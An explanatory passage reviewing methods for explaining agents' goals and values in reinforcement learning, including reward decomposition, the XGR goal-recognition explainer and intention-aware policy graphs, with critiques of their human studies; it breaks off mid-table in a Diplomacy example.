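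The separate Q-values are faithful only if they are all calculated for the same future behaviour. An earlier method calculated each one as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that kind of reward alone. In a small treasure-hunting game, an agent trained this way stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. This happened because its Q-value for gold was calculated as if it would fetch the gold after hitting the wall, and its Q-value for treasure as if it would fetch the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every Q-value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total Q-value.

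They also looked at an agent that lands a spacecraft, which loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. Designers often add smaller rewards to guide an agent during training, such as, in this case, rewards for slowing down and getting closer to the landing pad. The bars showed that these extra rewards drove almost all of the agent's choices near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Because the agent landed safely, its developers would have been unlikely to notice this by watching it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy separately from the values, and likewise recommends that developers use it to find out why training has gone wrong.

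The method has nothing to split if the agent only gets a reward for winning. The designers also define the kinds of reward, so the bars can't show a subgoal that earns no reward of its own.

### What people learned from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game that the researchers built for the study. At each of 14 points, it had to attack something in one of four parts of the map. Participants predicted what it would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

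One group saw reward bars, which split the Q-value of each possible attack into six kinds of reward. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Across all groups combined, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

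Part of the benefit may come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They told participants that the bars were the AI's prediction of the score it would receive, and participants then earned a quarter of the marks for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars. Some of those 36 may just have been repeating the introduction.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's actions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve over the session. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of those points, someone with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both tried to weigh everything they had seen and guessed wrong. People with both explanations also accounted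 for 63% of the timeouts. At another point, everyone who had only reward bars guessed wrong, perhaps because the bars didn't show how much the agent was attending to its own health.

In the study, Anderson and colleagues also found the kind of case that the NeurIPS reviewer later asked for, in which nobody had deliberately given an agent false expectations. The bars often showed a large expected penalty for harming friendly units even when the agent was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. They traced the penalty to the training method, which estimated the value of a policy that sometimes attacked at random to explore. The random attacks stopped after training, but the agent's estimates still allowed for them.

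Simulating the trained agent would not have revealed that it expected these penalties, because they never came. Eight participants noticed the problem, all of them among the about 60 who saw the reward bars. One wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid of what might happen".

### Splitting a Q-value by time

Neither belief maps nor reward bars show when the agent expects something to happen. An entry of 0.45 in the robot's map could mean an even chance of using a door at the next step, or a better chance of using it some steps later. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time step instead:

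$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1} R_{t+N-1}] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} R_{t+i}\right]$$

The agent's network outputs a separate number for the reward expected at each of the next $N$ steps, and one more for all the reward expected after that. In one example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, with a discount factor of 0.95.

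| Route | Now | In 1 step | In 2 steps | In 3 steps | In 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The two Q-values are close and don't show how different the routes are. The split shows that both routes earn 4 points and that the drone goes down because it gets some of those points sooner.

The network learns these numbers much as Yau and colleagues' agent learns its map. It learns the number for the current step from the reward the agent receives. It learns the number for each later step from the next state's number for one step earlier, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move.

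Towers and colleagues point out that their split can't be worked out from an ordinary Q-value, the same obstacle that Yau and colleagues found for belief maps. Towers's team got round it by training new agents to imitate existing Atari-playing agents while also learning the split. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. But the split describes what the new agent expects. If the original had odd expectations, like the blackjack player's, the new agent could play equally well without sharing them. The safest course would be to use the new agent in place of the old one, so that the explanation and the behaviour come from the same network.

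In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, the retrained agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. It was very confident about the next two rewards and less sure exactly when later ones would come. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared the agent's predictions for firing now and for doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, but after that the two predictions were the same, presumably because an agent that waited would fire a moment later anyway. A contrastive explanation of why it fired instead of waiting could therefore include that the choice made very little difference, which viewers can't learn from most explanations of this kind.

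The numbers don't show what the rewards are for. People who know Space Invaders can guess that a reward every eight or nine steps means a hit on an alien, but a newcomer would learn only that the agent expects points. Ruggeri and colleagues' taxi avoids this problem by predicting named events at each step, though someone first has to decide which events to name. Towers and colleagues did not test their explanations on people in this paper, but a later study did so with Ms. Pac-Man.

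## Why one goal was inferred and not another in Sokoban

Belief maps and reward bars use numbers from inside an agent, but some observers, like a StarCraft commentator, see only the agent's moves. They may have to defend a guess about its goal by answering "why goal $g$?" or "why not goal $h$?". Alshehri and colleagues studied how people answer these questions about the puzzle game Sokoban, then built a program, XGR ("explainable goal recognition"), that answers them in a similar way.

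A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto storage locations. The player can't pull boxes, so to move one down, they must first walk around to get above it. This makes Sokoban a good game for guessing goals, because the player's position often shows which push comes next.

### How people defend a guess

Alshehri and colleagues recruited 36 people online and showed each 18 unfinished games. In the simplest version, the player had to deliver one box to one of three locations. The harder versions had two boxes and more locations, and one let the player push both boxes at once. Some players took the shortest route, while others made detours or got stuck.

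After each clip, participants rated how likely each goal was and explained their ratings. Twelve explained why they had rated a goal as the most likely, twelve explained why they had not rated the other goals as the most likely, and twelve explained both. After the researchers removed gibberish, very short answers and answers from people who had rushed, 828 of the 864 explanations remained.

The main finding was that people justify a guess by pointing to one telling move, which is what an observational marker usually is in Sokoban. One participant noted that "The player positioned itself on top of the box" and concluded from that one step that the player would push the box down to goal 2. When participants explained why they had rejected a goal, they often cited a move that counted against it.

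Across Sokoban and StarCraft, telling moves were the fourth most common of 17 categories in the explanations, behind objects, places and the player's future actions. They are still the part of an explanation that connects the player's behaviour to a goal, whereas almost any sentence about Sokoban mentions a box or a place.

Many of the future actions participants mentioned just completed the thought, like the push in the example above. Participants considered what could happen under different conditions mainly when they were very unsure of the goal, because the player's moves suited none of the goals well. One participant warned that if the player kept pushing the two boxes together, one box could never get back onto a goal. People probably do this because a string of bad moves contains no good evidence for any goal. XGR cites only past moves, so its explanations are least useful in these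 games.

The question also affected how much people compared goals. People who were asked both "why" and "why not" tended to support the likely goal when answering the first and argue against the other goals when answering the second. People who were asked only one of the questions more often did both in the same answer.

### From moves to an answer

XGR needs another program to infer the goal. In *Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023) used one called Mirroring, which starts by finding the shortest route to each possible goal. After every move, it finds the shortest route to each goal from the player's new position, adds the moves already made, and compares the total with the original route. The more the player's moves have lengthened the route to a goal, the lower the probability Mirroring gives that goal. XGR would also work with other goal recognisers, including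 ones trained on recorded games, as long as they give a probability for every goal after every move.

XGR turns these probabilities into scores. If $g$ is the predicted goal and $h$ is a rejected one, the score for move $o_i$ is

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid o_1, \dots, o_i)}{P(h \mid o_1, \dots, o_i)}$$

A score of zero means that the two goals are equally likely after that move, and a positive score favours $g$.

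To answer "why $g$?", XGR cites the move with the highest score. To answer "why not $h$?", it cites the move with the lowest score and adds what the player should have done instead. This alternative is the first step of a route to $h$ that a planner computes from the position just before the cited move.

In the researchers' example, a player starts at the left of a grid with 45 cells and three possible goals. Mirroring predicts goal 2.

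| Move | Score for goal 2 over goal 1 | Change since the previous move | Score for goal 2 over goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4: right, from cell 19 to 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: right, to cell 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 6: right, to cell 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 7: right, to cell 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 8: up, to cell 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

To answer "why goal 2?", XGR cites the player's move up from cell 26 to cell 17 because that move has the highest score, 0.85. XGR doesn't use the "change" column. To answer "why not goal 1?", it cites the move right from cell 23 to cell 24 and explains that the player would have moved up to cell 14 if it had wanted goal 1. For "why not goal 3?", it cites the move up to cell 17 again and explains that the player would have moved right to cell 27 if it had wanted goal 3.

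Alshehri and colleagues point out that a player could also reach goal 2 through cell 27 by a slightly longer route, so that last alternative, a move to the right, would not have ruled out goal 2.

Explaining the inference usually takes much less time than making it. On eight standard sets of goal recognition problems, XGR added between about 1.5% and 45% to the running time, and the planner accounted for most of that.

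### Why the latest move tends to win

The eighth move is an odd reason to think that the goal is 2 and not 1, because by then the player had already walked three cells past the turning for goal 1. The move has the highest score only because each score covers everything the player has done so far. As long as the player keeps heading away from a rejected goal, the score keeps rising, so the latest move has the highest score.

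XGR's designers call these scores "weight of evidence", but the term usually means something else. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good gives its basic property as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The log-odds are the logarithm of how many times likelier one goal is than the other, so a move's weight is the change it makes to the score. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* reproduces a version of Good's definition that makes this explicit, in which the odds before and after the new evidence both take account of what was already known.

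*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method that XGR extends, and it uses the term "weight of evidence" as Good does. The weights of separate pieces of evidence add up to the weight of the whole, provided that each piece is weighed in light of the earlier ones. XGR's scores don't add up to the correct total. Their sum is 2.33, which would make goal 2 about ten times as likely as goal 1, when it is about 2.3 times as likely. The changes add up to 0.85, which is correct.

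The discrepancy arises because Alshehri and colleagues simplify the right definition, which is the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before it. They drop the earlier odds because they assume all goals were equally likely. The goals were equally likely before the player's first move, but by the eighth move, goal 2 was already twice as likely as goal 1.

With the usual definition, the weights of the last four moves are 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The fifth move is now the best reason to prefer goal 2 to goal 1. The eighth is the weakest of the four, but it is still the right answer to "why goal 2 and not goal 3?" because no other move separates those two goals. A good answer to "why goal 2?" would therefore cite both moves, saying that the player went past the turning for goal 1 and then turned up, away from goal 3.

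However, the fifth move's lead over the next three may not mean much. The published scores are what Mirroring would produce if goal 1 were six moves from the start and every further step added two moves to the route, one out and one back. Two extra moves are a third of a six-move route but only a sixth of a twelve-move one, so each further step affects the score less than the one before. It might be better to tell the viewer that the player walked past the turning and kept going.

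All of these weights are small. I. J. Good thought the smallest weight people can perceive was equivalent to about 0.23 here, and only the fifth move clearly exceeds that. The scores also imply that after all eight moves, goal 2 has a probability of about 44%, compared with 37% for goal 3. "Because it moved up" sounds much more certain than that, so XGR's answers ought to include the probabilities.

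The problem affects "why not" answers less. For these, XGR cites the move with the lowest score, which is the earliest one that distinguished the goals and often also the one that mattered most. But if the scores were 0.05, 0.60 and 0.70, XGR would cite the first move, although the second changed the score far more.

XGR's designers have since changed how it chooses evidence against a goal. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such evidence accumulates, and now choose the observation that causes the largest drop in the score. They still choose evidence for a goal by the highest total. In their example, a car could be going to a park, a petrol station or a supermarket. The supermarket's score rises from 0.26 to 0.51 at the fifth observation, when the car passes the turn-off for the petrol station, and to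 0.64 at the sixth. The program cites the sixth observation, though the fifth raised the score about twice as much.

### Whether people choose the same moves

To find out whether XGR's answers resemble human ones, Alshehri and colleagues asked three graduate students to annotate 15 Sokoban games. The students saw which goals Mirroring had predicted and which it had rejected. They then marked the one or two moves that best answered "why?" and "why not?", and suggested a move that would have pointed to a rejected goal.

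XGR agreed fully with the students on "why" in 11 of the 15 games (73%) and on "why not" in 14 (93%). The planner's alternative moves completely matched the students' in 11 games. The agreement is good, but it doesn't show which scoring method is better, because if a clip ends just as the player commits to a goal, the last move is a sensible answer under either method. The turn upwards that separated goals 2 and 3 on the grid is an example.

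In one of the mismatches, the player could push two boxes at once, and had to stand to the right of them to reach the predicted pair of goals or to the left to reach the others. XGR's answer to "why" was the eighth and last move, which brought the player towards the right-hand side. The students chose the second and seventh moves. XGR had ranked the second move below all the later ones because it ranked the moves in reverse order, from the eighth to the second.

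The students also gave the second move in answer to "why not", and the researchers found the same overlap in the other mismatches. The researchers suggest that the students confused the two questions or preferred one to the other. But "why these goals and not those?" and "why not those goals?" concern the same contrast, so it makes sense to give the same answer to both. The students may well have picked the move that changed the odds most, though the published ranking omits the scores needed to confirm this.

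The researchers later showed the students both answers for the games on which they had differed from XGR, and all three preferred XGR's. Only three people judged a few games, but the result suggests that people may accept a different move from the one they would have picked themselves.

### Whether the answers help people recognise a goal

Alshehri and colleagues next analysed responses from people recruited online, comparing 32 who saw XGR's explanations with 33 who saw none. Everyone watched six ten-second Sokoban clips, saw Mirroring's output and said what they thought the player's goal was. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The researchers call this task prediction, but it tests whether people can identify the goal.

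People who saw explanations scored significantly higher (p = 0.03). But both groups had already seen Mirroring's output, so the explanations may have helped mainly by persuading people to agree with it. People who saw explanations also rated the system significantly more reliable and safe, but their ratings of its predictability and their confidence in it were not significantly higher. The researchers conclude that better understanding increases trust, but they only compared the two groups and didn't test whether people who understood the system better also trusted it more.

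The reports of this experiment also differ. The 2023 paper describes 60 participants and gives a p-value of 0.05 for the same comparison. Yet the satisfaction ratings in both papers, which average 86 to 89 out of 100, are identical to the second decimal place. The result is encouraging, but I'd trust it more if someone repeated the experiment.

Choosing which moves to cite by how much they change the odds may not make explanations more helpful. da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, tested a similar approach with 141 people. Their goal recogniser predicts which missions a team of planetary rovers is attempting. One kind of explanation cites the observations that most increased the probability of the predicted missions, giving older observations less weight. For example, one explanation cited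 a rover's drive from one location to another, which made two missions about 10 and 8 percentage points more likely.

These explanations made no significant difference to how accurately people judged the missions. Longer explanations also included any observation that didn't fit the predicted missions, and any mission that fitted every observation but that the recogniser hadn't predicted. People who read these gave higher ratings to the correct missions when the recogniser was at least partly right. But when it was wrong, they mostly stuck with its prediction, even though they had just read what was wrong with it. They still preferred the longer explanations when they saw both kinds side by side.

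### Deciding about suspicious ships

The largest test used illegal fishing instead of Sokoban. Alshehri and colleagues analysed responses from 280 people who looked at eight maps of ships at sea. Some ships entered prohibited areas, avoided surveillance or switched off their signals. Participants judged which of three ports each ship was heading for and whether the Coast Guard should intercept it.

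One group had only the map, and a second also saw the goal recogniser's predictions. A third saw the predictions along with the informative observations, and a fourth was also told what the ship would have done if it had been heading elsewhere.

People who saw only the predictions judged the destination significantly less accurately than people with no help (p = 0.002). People who also saw the full explanations were more accurate than those who saw only the predictions (p < 0.001), but their advantage over people with no help was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The explanations therefore seem to have mostly undone the harm the predictions caused.

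When people saw only the telling observations, they followed the recogniser's wrong predictions more often than when they saw no explanation. Adding what the ship would have done instead lowered that rate again, and also made people less likely to reject correct predictions. This is probably the best evidence in these studies for answering "why not?" as well as "why?". People can check an alternative against the map, whereas a supporting observation gives them a reason to agree with the prediction.

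None of this helped with the Coast Guard decision, on which the four groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.98). The explanations also slowed people down. The researchers suggest that this decision was too demanding because participants had to combine several kinds of evidence.

In the later study, Alshehri and colleagues showed people evidence for and against each goal instead of telling them which was most likely. They tested this on 275 people with a recogniser that was wrong half the time. On destination predictions, the new format beat XGR without probabilities in three of the four harder scenarios, but XGR with probabilities in only one. People were less likely to go along with the recogniser's mistakes, but made more errors when it was right. The results for the Coast Guard decision were again mixed.

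### Why the player wants that goal

XGR's answers give evidence of which goal the player has, but they don't explain why the player has it. The answer "It moved right, past the turning" would be just as good if the player had chosen goal 2 at random or was following someone else's orders.

This doesn't matter much on a grid where one goal is as good as another, but it could matter at sea. A ship's signal may disappear because the crew is hiding something, or because of bad weather or poor coverage. XGR can cite the lost signal as evidence of an intention to hide, but the Coast Guard would also want to know what the crew might be hiding, and why.

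XGR also assumes that the player acts sensibly. Its explanation that the player would have moved up if it had wanted goal 1 describes what an efficient player would have done. A player who misread the map might want goal 1 and still walk past the turning. XGR would then give a clear and convincing reason for the wrong conclusion, and only someone who knew what the player believed could correct it.

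## A cooking agent whose goals are inferred from its behaviour

XGR has to assume that players take sensible routes, because it judges each player from a single unfinished game. Someone with hundreds of recordings of the same agent can instead measure what it usually does, sensible or not. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this to answer questions about agents whose internal workings can't be inspected and whose rewards may be unknown. They summarise the agent's behaviour in a policy graph, propose goals it might have, and calculate how likely it is to achieve each goal from any point in the game. They call the result an intention-aware policy graph. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter, revised version of this work.

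The agents play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with the object in front of it. The pair scores only when one of them delivers a soup.

### Turning recordings into a graph

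The method starts with 1,500 recorded games. Someone picks a few facts that people would use to describe a moment in the game, such as what the cook is holding, how full the pot is, and which move would bring the cook closer to the dishes. Moments with the same description are the same state. A program then counts how often the agent took each action in each state and which state came next. The states become the points of the graph, and each arrow between them has a probability.

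Longer descriptions capture more of what the agent responds to, but each state then turns up less often in the recordings, which makes the probabilities less certain. One way to check a description is to let a new agent play by drawing its actions from the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for a cook that had learned to work with an imitation of a human player. In a cramped kitchen, where the original pair scored 251 on average, the copy scored 61 points less with the shortest description and 7 less with the longest. In a divided kitchen, where the original pair scored 108, the copy lost all 108 points unless the description included the partner's position, in which case it lost none. (The paper's formula would make these differences gains, but a difference equal to the whole score is almost certainly a loss.)

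Researchers now build similar graphs for agents based on language models. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and Happe (2026) had an agent look for security holes in 12 vulnerable machines and recovered the graphs from recordings of its runs.

### Calculating an intention

The graph doesn't contain any goals yet, so people have to propose them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a proposed goal a desire, and define it as taking a particular action in certain states. For instance, the desire to serve means interacting while holding soup and facing the serving counter. They also proposed desires to put an onion in an empty pot and to add one to a pot that already has some.

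The agent's intention to fulfil a desire $d$ from a state $s$ is the probability that it will end up doing so:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{q \in T(s,d)} P(q)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } q)$$

Here $a_d$ is the action that fulfils the desire, and $T(s,d)$ is the set of routes from $s$ to a state where the agent could take that action, without taking it earlier on the route. The probability of a route, $P(q)$, is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

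The program works backwards from the states in which the agent can fulfil the desire. The made-up graph below comes from 1,000 recorded moments, 452 of them in the four states shown. The agent never went on to deliver soup after taking an action that isn't in the table.

| State | Times seen | What the agent did next | Intention to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty hands, soup ready | 200 | Fetched a dish 100 times (to state 2) | 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27 |
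| 2. Holding a dish, facing the pot | 100 | Took the soup 80 times (to state 3) | 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.54 |
| 3. Holding soup | 80 | Walked to the counter 72 times (to state 4) | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| 4. Holding soup, facing the counter | 72 | Delivered it 54 times | 0.75 |

An intention in this sense is a forecast from past behaviour. If someone had listed emptying the pot as a desire, the cook would appear to intend that too whenever it was about to take the soup. Ward and colleagues' test could separate aims from side effects, but it requires researchers to intervene in the game, whereas a policy graph needs only recordings. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions this way may not be strictly correct, but they defend it as useful because people do the same to each other all the time.

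### Answering what, how and why

To answer "what do you intend to do now?", the program lists every desire for which the intention reaches the commitment threshold, which the researchers mostly set at 0.5. In their example, the cook with the human-like partner stands at a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hand. Its intention to serve is 0.505, just above the threshold, so the answer is that it intends to serve soup. The researchers traced the low figure to the partner, who was close to the dishes and might have been about to take one. The partner tended to get stuck holding a dish with no soup to put in it, and the cook often gave up serving and left the soup to the partner.

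The program answers "How do you plan to do it?" with a route through the graph. From each state, it moves to whichever next state has the highest intention. In the example, the cook would interact with the pot, go right, go down and interact with the counter. This route assumes that everything goes well, so the researchers also offer a version that samples possible futures at random, including some in which the cook gives up. The published route has exactly the same figures as one in the 2024 paper for a state where the intention was 0.82, so the figures may not belong to this state. The route is also the observer's, and the graph gives no evidence that the cook, which learned by reinforcement learning, planned anything.

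For "why take this action here?", the program calculates how much the action can be expected to raise each intention that reaches the threshold:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, I_d(s') - I_d(s)$$

In the researchers' example, the cook interacts with the pot because this raises its intention to serve by 0.08. In the made-up graph, taking the soup in state 2 raises it from 0.54 to 0.675. An action may also lower the intention on average but have some chance of raising it, as with buying a lottery ticket. The program can report that chance and the size of the gain. It treats an action as unintentional if no intention reaches the threshold, or if the action helps none of those that do.

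This calculation gives an action less credit when the agent takes it more reliably. If the cook in the made-up graph took the soup every time, its intention in state 2 would already be 0.675, and taking the soup wouldn't raise it. This probably explains an odd answer in the 2024 paper, in which a cook picks up soup because doing so has a 0.99 probability of raising its intention to serve by 0.01, even though the cook couldn't have served that soup without picking it up.

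Comparing the action with a foil would be more informative. For example, putting the dish down in state 2 would cut the intention to zero. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking "why" about two actions and comparing the answers, but this only works for actions that appear in the recordings. At the pot, the cook had only interacted, gone up or gone down, so the graph can't be used to explain why it didn't go left.

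Some actions don't further any desire on the list. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 short recordings of a vehicle in city traffic. In one recording, another car cuts in and the vehicle brakes. The program explains that braking furthers a lane change to the left, because it has a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues call the increase negligible and suspect that the vehicle was avoiding an obstacle, a desire that wasn't on their list. It would have been better for the program to answer that the braking had no known purpose.

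The answers to "what", "how" and "why" questions are all forward-looking. Even when an action is already over, the answer to "why" gives its intended outcome. Earlier policy graphs explained actions by the present situation instead. For example, a robot might have moved north because it was south of the delivery area and carrying a part. The evidence for the new answers comes from the past, since every probability is based on moments that someone can look up. The graph is therefore well suited to explaining why anyone should believe that the agent has a goal, but it can't explain why the agent has that goal, a question the researchers leave aside.

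### How much of the behaviour gets an explanation

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures to judge a graph. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states with at least one intention above the threshold. Reliability is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the program has attributed it. Raising the threshold leaves more behaviour unexplained but makes the remaining explanations safer, as in the made-up graph:

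| Commitment threshold | States with an intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 45% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 4 | 25% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 3 and 4 | 15% | 71% |

These are the published results at a threshold of 0.5:

| Agent | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Cook trained from scratch, divided kitchen, on the side with the pots | 77% | 91% |
| Cooks that specialise in serving, cramped kitchen | About 15% | Very high |
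| Cooks on the side without pots, divided kitchen | None | None |
| Cook that acts at random, cramped kitchen | Under 0.1% | Apparently high |
| Vehicle in city traffic | 75.7% | 92.0% |

The first measure is called "interpretability", but it only shows how often the program has an answer. Nobody has checked whether people understand the answers. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not include studies with people, and Montese and colleagues only plan one.

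The 15% for the serving cooks is puzzlingly low. The formula has no time limit, so a cook that waits for soup still fulfils the desire when it eventually serves it, and one that serves soup throughout the game should have an intention close to 1 almost everywhere. The researchers attribute the 15% to cooks that seem idle most of the time, but it probably comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which drops a route once its contribution falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. In the 2024 paper, each step by one of these cooks was about as uncertain as two coin tosses, so the calculation would drop a typical route after six or seven steps. If that is right, the measure depends heavily on a technical setting unrelated to the agent's goals.

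Reliability has a different weakness, because the program calculates it from the graph's own probabilities and doesn't check it against new games. In the divided kitchen, the cook's copy scored nothing with the shorter descriptions and did as well as the original with the longer ones. Yet the two measures hardly differed between these descriptions. A graph can apparently look reliable while missing something that the agent's play depends on, such as where its partner is. (The copy may also have failed by getting stuck in one place, which would say less about the rest of the graph.)

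The random cook is another example of how different a forecast can be from an intention. The method attributes an intention to it in the rare states where random moves are likely to fulfil a desire eventually, such as when it already has soup and is next to the counter. Because these states are so rare, interpretability does at least distinguish this cook from the competent ones.

The graphs were good for finding cooks that weren't doing their job. In a third kitchen, the cook with the human-like partner seemed to be doing its job, since the pair scored a respectable 102. But the graph showed that this cook never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, so its partner had done all the work.

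### Goals that nobody proposed

People supply the list of desires, so the program can't identify a goal that nobody thought of. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues considered having a program find the desires, for example by looking for states in which the agent almost always does the same thing. They decided against it because such patterns can be coincidental, and people would still have to work out why the agent might want the result.

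Their reply to the objection is that there are ways to spot missing goals. Someone can plot the agent's intentions over a game and look for stretches in which it has none, or in which an intention stays high for a long time without being fulfilled. After watching those stretches, that person can propose new desires and recalculate.

The researchers tried this on one game in the divided kitchen. The cook had no intention between steps 200 and 280, when both pots contained finished soup. It needed a dish, but its partner kept passing onions over the counter. After step 300, the cook was holding soup next to the serving counter, but it kept turning and trying to pick up an onion in front of it. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the shared counter clear, because its partner can't pass dishes over a full counter. That goal wasn't on their list, and they found it by looking at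 a stretch the graph couldn't explain. They don't report adding it to the graph to see whether it accounts for the cook's behaviour elsewhere.

The reply works less well for goals that leave no behaviour unexplained. Suppose a cook serves soup only to free up the pot. The desire to serve would already account for everything it does, so nobody would have reason to look further. Finding an intention for 77% of behaviour therefore doesn't mean that people have understood all of that behaviour correctly.

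It must also be possible to describe a new desire using the chosen facts. The vehicle recordings don't include the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues had to treat every light as red. In 16.4% of the cases where the program attributed an intention to slow down or stop, the vehicle did neither, most likely because many of the lights were green.

Proposing desires by hand lets people check for goals they hope an agent doesn't have. Montese and colleagues included several unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign. The program attributed this intention to the vehicle 3.2% of the time, and the vehicle fulfilled it in 90.2% of those cases. These results are a good reason to look at the recordings. However, "ignoring" suggests that the vehicle noticed the sign, and the graph shows only that it was likely to drive on.

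### Several intentions at once

An agent can have more than one intention at a time, because the program calculates each separately. At one point in the divided kitchen, the cook intended to add an onion to both pots, and then chose one. The researchers concluded that it picked at random. The two numbers show that both outcomes were likely, but not whether the cook preferred one or whether filling one pot got in the way of filling the other.

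*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a plan for a doctoral thesis, sets out to explain such choices. Two intentions can be independent, one can help the other, or they can conflict. In Montese's example, a vehicle intends to change lanes and to stay safe, and at first it can do both. When another car cuts in, it has to choose. A good answer would be that it stopped because it put safety ahead of the lane change. This explains why the vehicle dropped one goal for another, much like the answer Langley and colleagues' commander wanted from the robot. The earlier program had cited a lane change as the reason for braking in a very similar situation, so the better answer depends on someone having added safety to the list.

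To find an agent's priorities, Montese first has to separate what the agent is trying to do from what it can do. A low intention can mean either that the agent is doing something else or that it cannot fulfil the desire. According to the 2025 paper, the cook in the divided kitchen spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. The researchers say that no intentional behaviour can exist when the means are missing, but most people would still say that a cook waiting for onions intends to make soup.

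To solve this, Montese also calculates a "potential intention", the highest value the intention could reach if the agent picked the best action at every step. In state 2 of the made-up graph, the cook's intention to serve is 0.54, but its potential intention is 1 if every action there works as expected. The difference comes entirely from the cook's own choices. If it had no dish and no way to get one, both values would be low.

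A large difference between the two values could mean that the agent has other priorities or that it is bad at the task. The cook that kept reaching for an onion with soup in its hands was a few moves from a delivery, so its potential intention to serve would presumably have been high. It may have prioritised a clear counter, or it may have acted badly because the situation never came up in the recordings. Montese's work is still in progress and has no results yet on how often observers could tell these two explanations apart.

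## Explaining goals among rivals and partners in Diplomacy and driving

The Overcooked cook's decision whether to serve its soup depended partly on what its partner was about to do. When several agents have partly conflicting interests, most moves depend on other agents in this way. An army may defend a neighbour because a third player is about to attack it, and a car may change lanes because the car in front seems about to take the next exit.

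In *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024) designed explanations for games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Their main example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War and try to capture 18 supply centres. All orders take effect at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support another player's. The researchers used the version without messages, so players can show friendliness or hostility only through their moves.

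### Who gains and who loses from a move

All three methods simulate the next turn many times, drawing each player's orders from a policy. A trained network then estimates how strong each player's position is.

To explain a move $a$, the first method fixes that move, lets everyone else play freely and averages the results for each player $j$:

$$U_j(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_j + \gamma V_j(s')\right]$$

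$R_j$ is the player's reward for the turn, and $V_j(s')$ is the network's estimate of the player's future reward from the new position. The result shows whom the move helps and whom it hurts. The second method shows the most common orders of every other player in those simulations, so the viewer can see what the move is a response to. The third lets all the players choose freely and calculates how strongly each pair's results correlate. A positive correlation suggests that two players' interests currently coincide, and a negative correlation suggests that they conflict.

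In the published example, Austria attacks Venice, which belongs to Italy, and helps Turkey stop Italy from taking Constantinople. The numbers below are made up, and real estimates need far more than four simulations.

| | Austria | Turkey | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free simulation 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Free simulation 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Free simulation 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Free simulation 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
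| Average | 7 | 6 | 7 |
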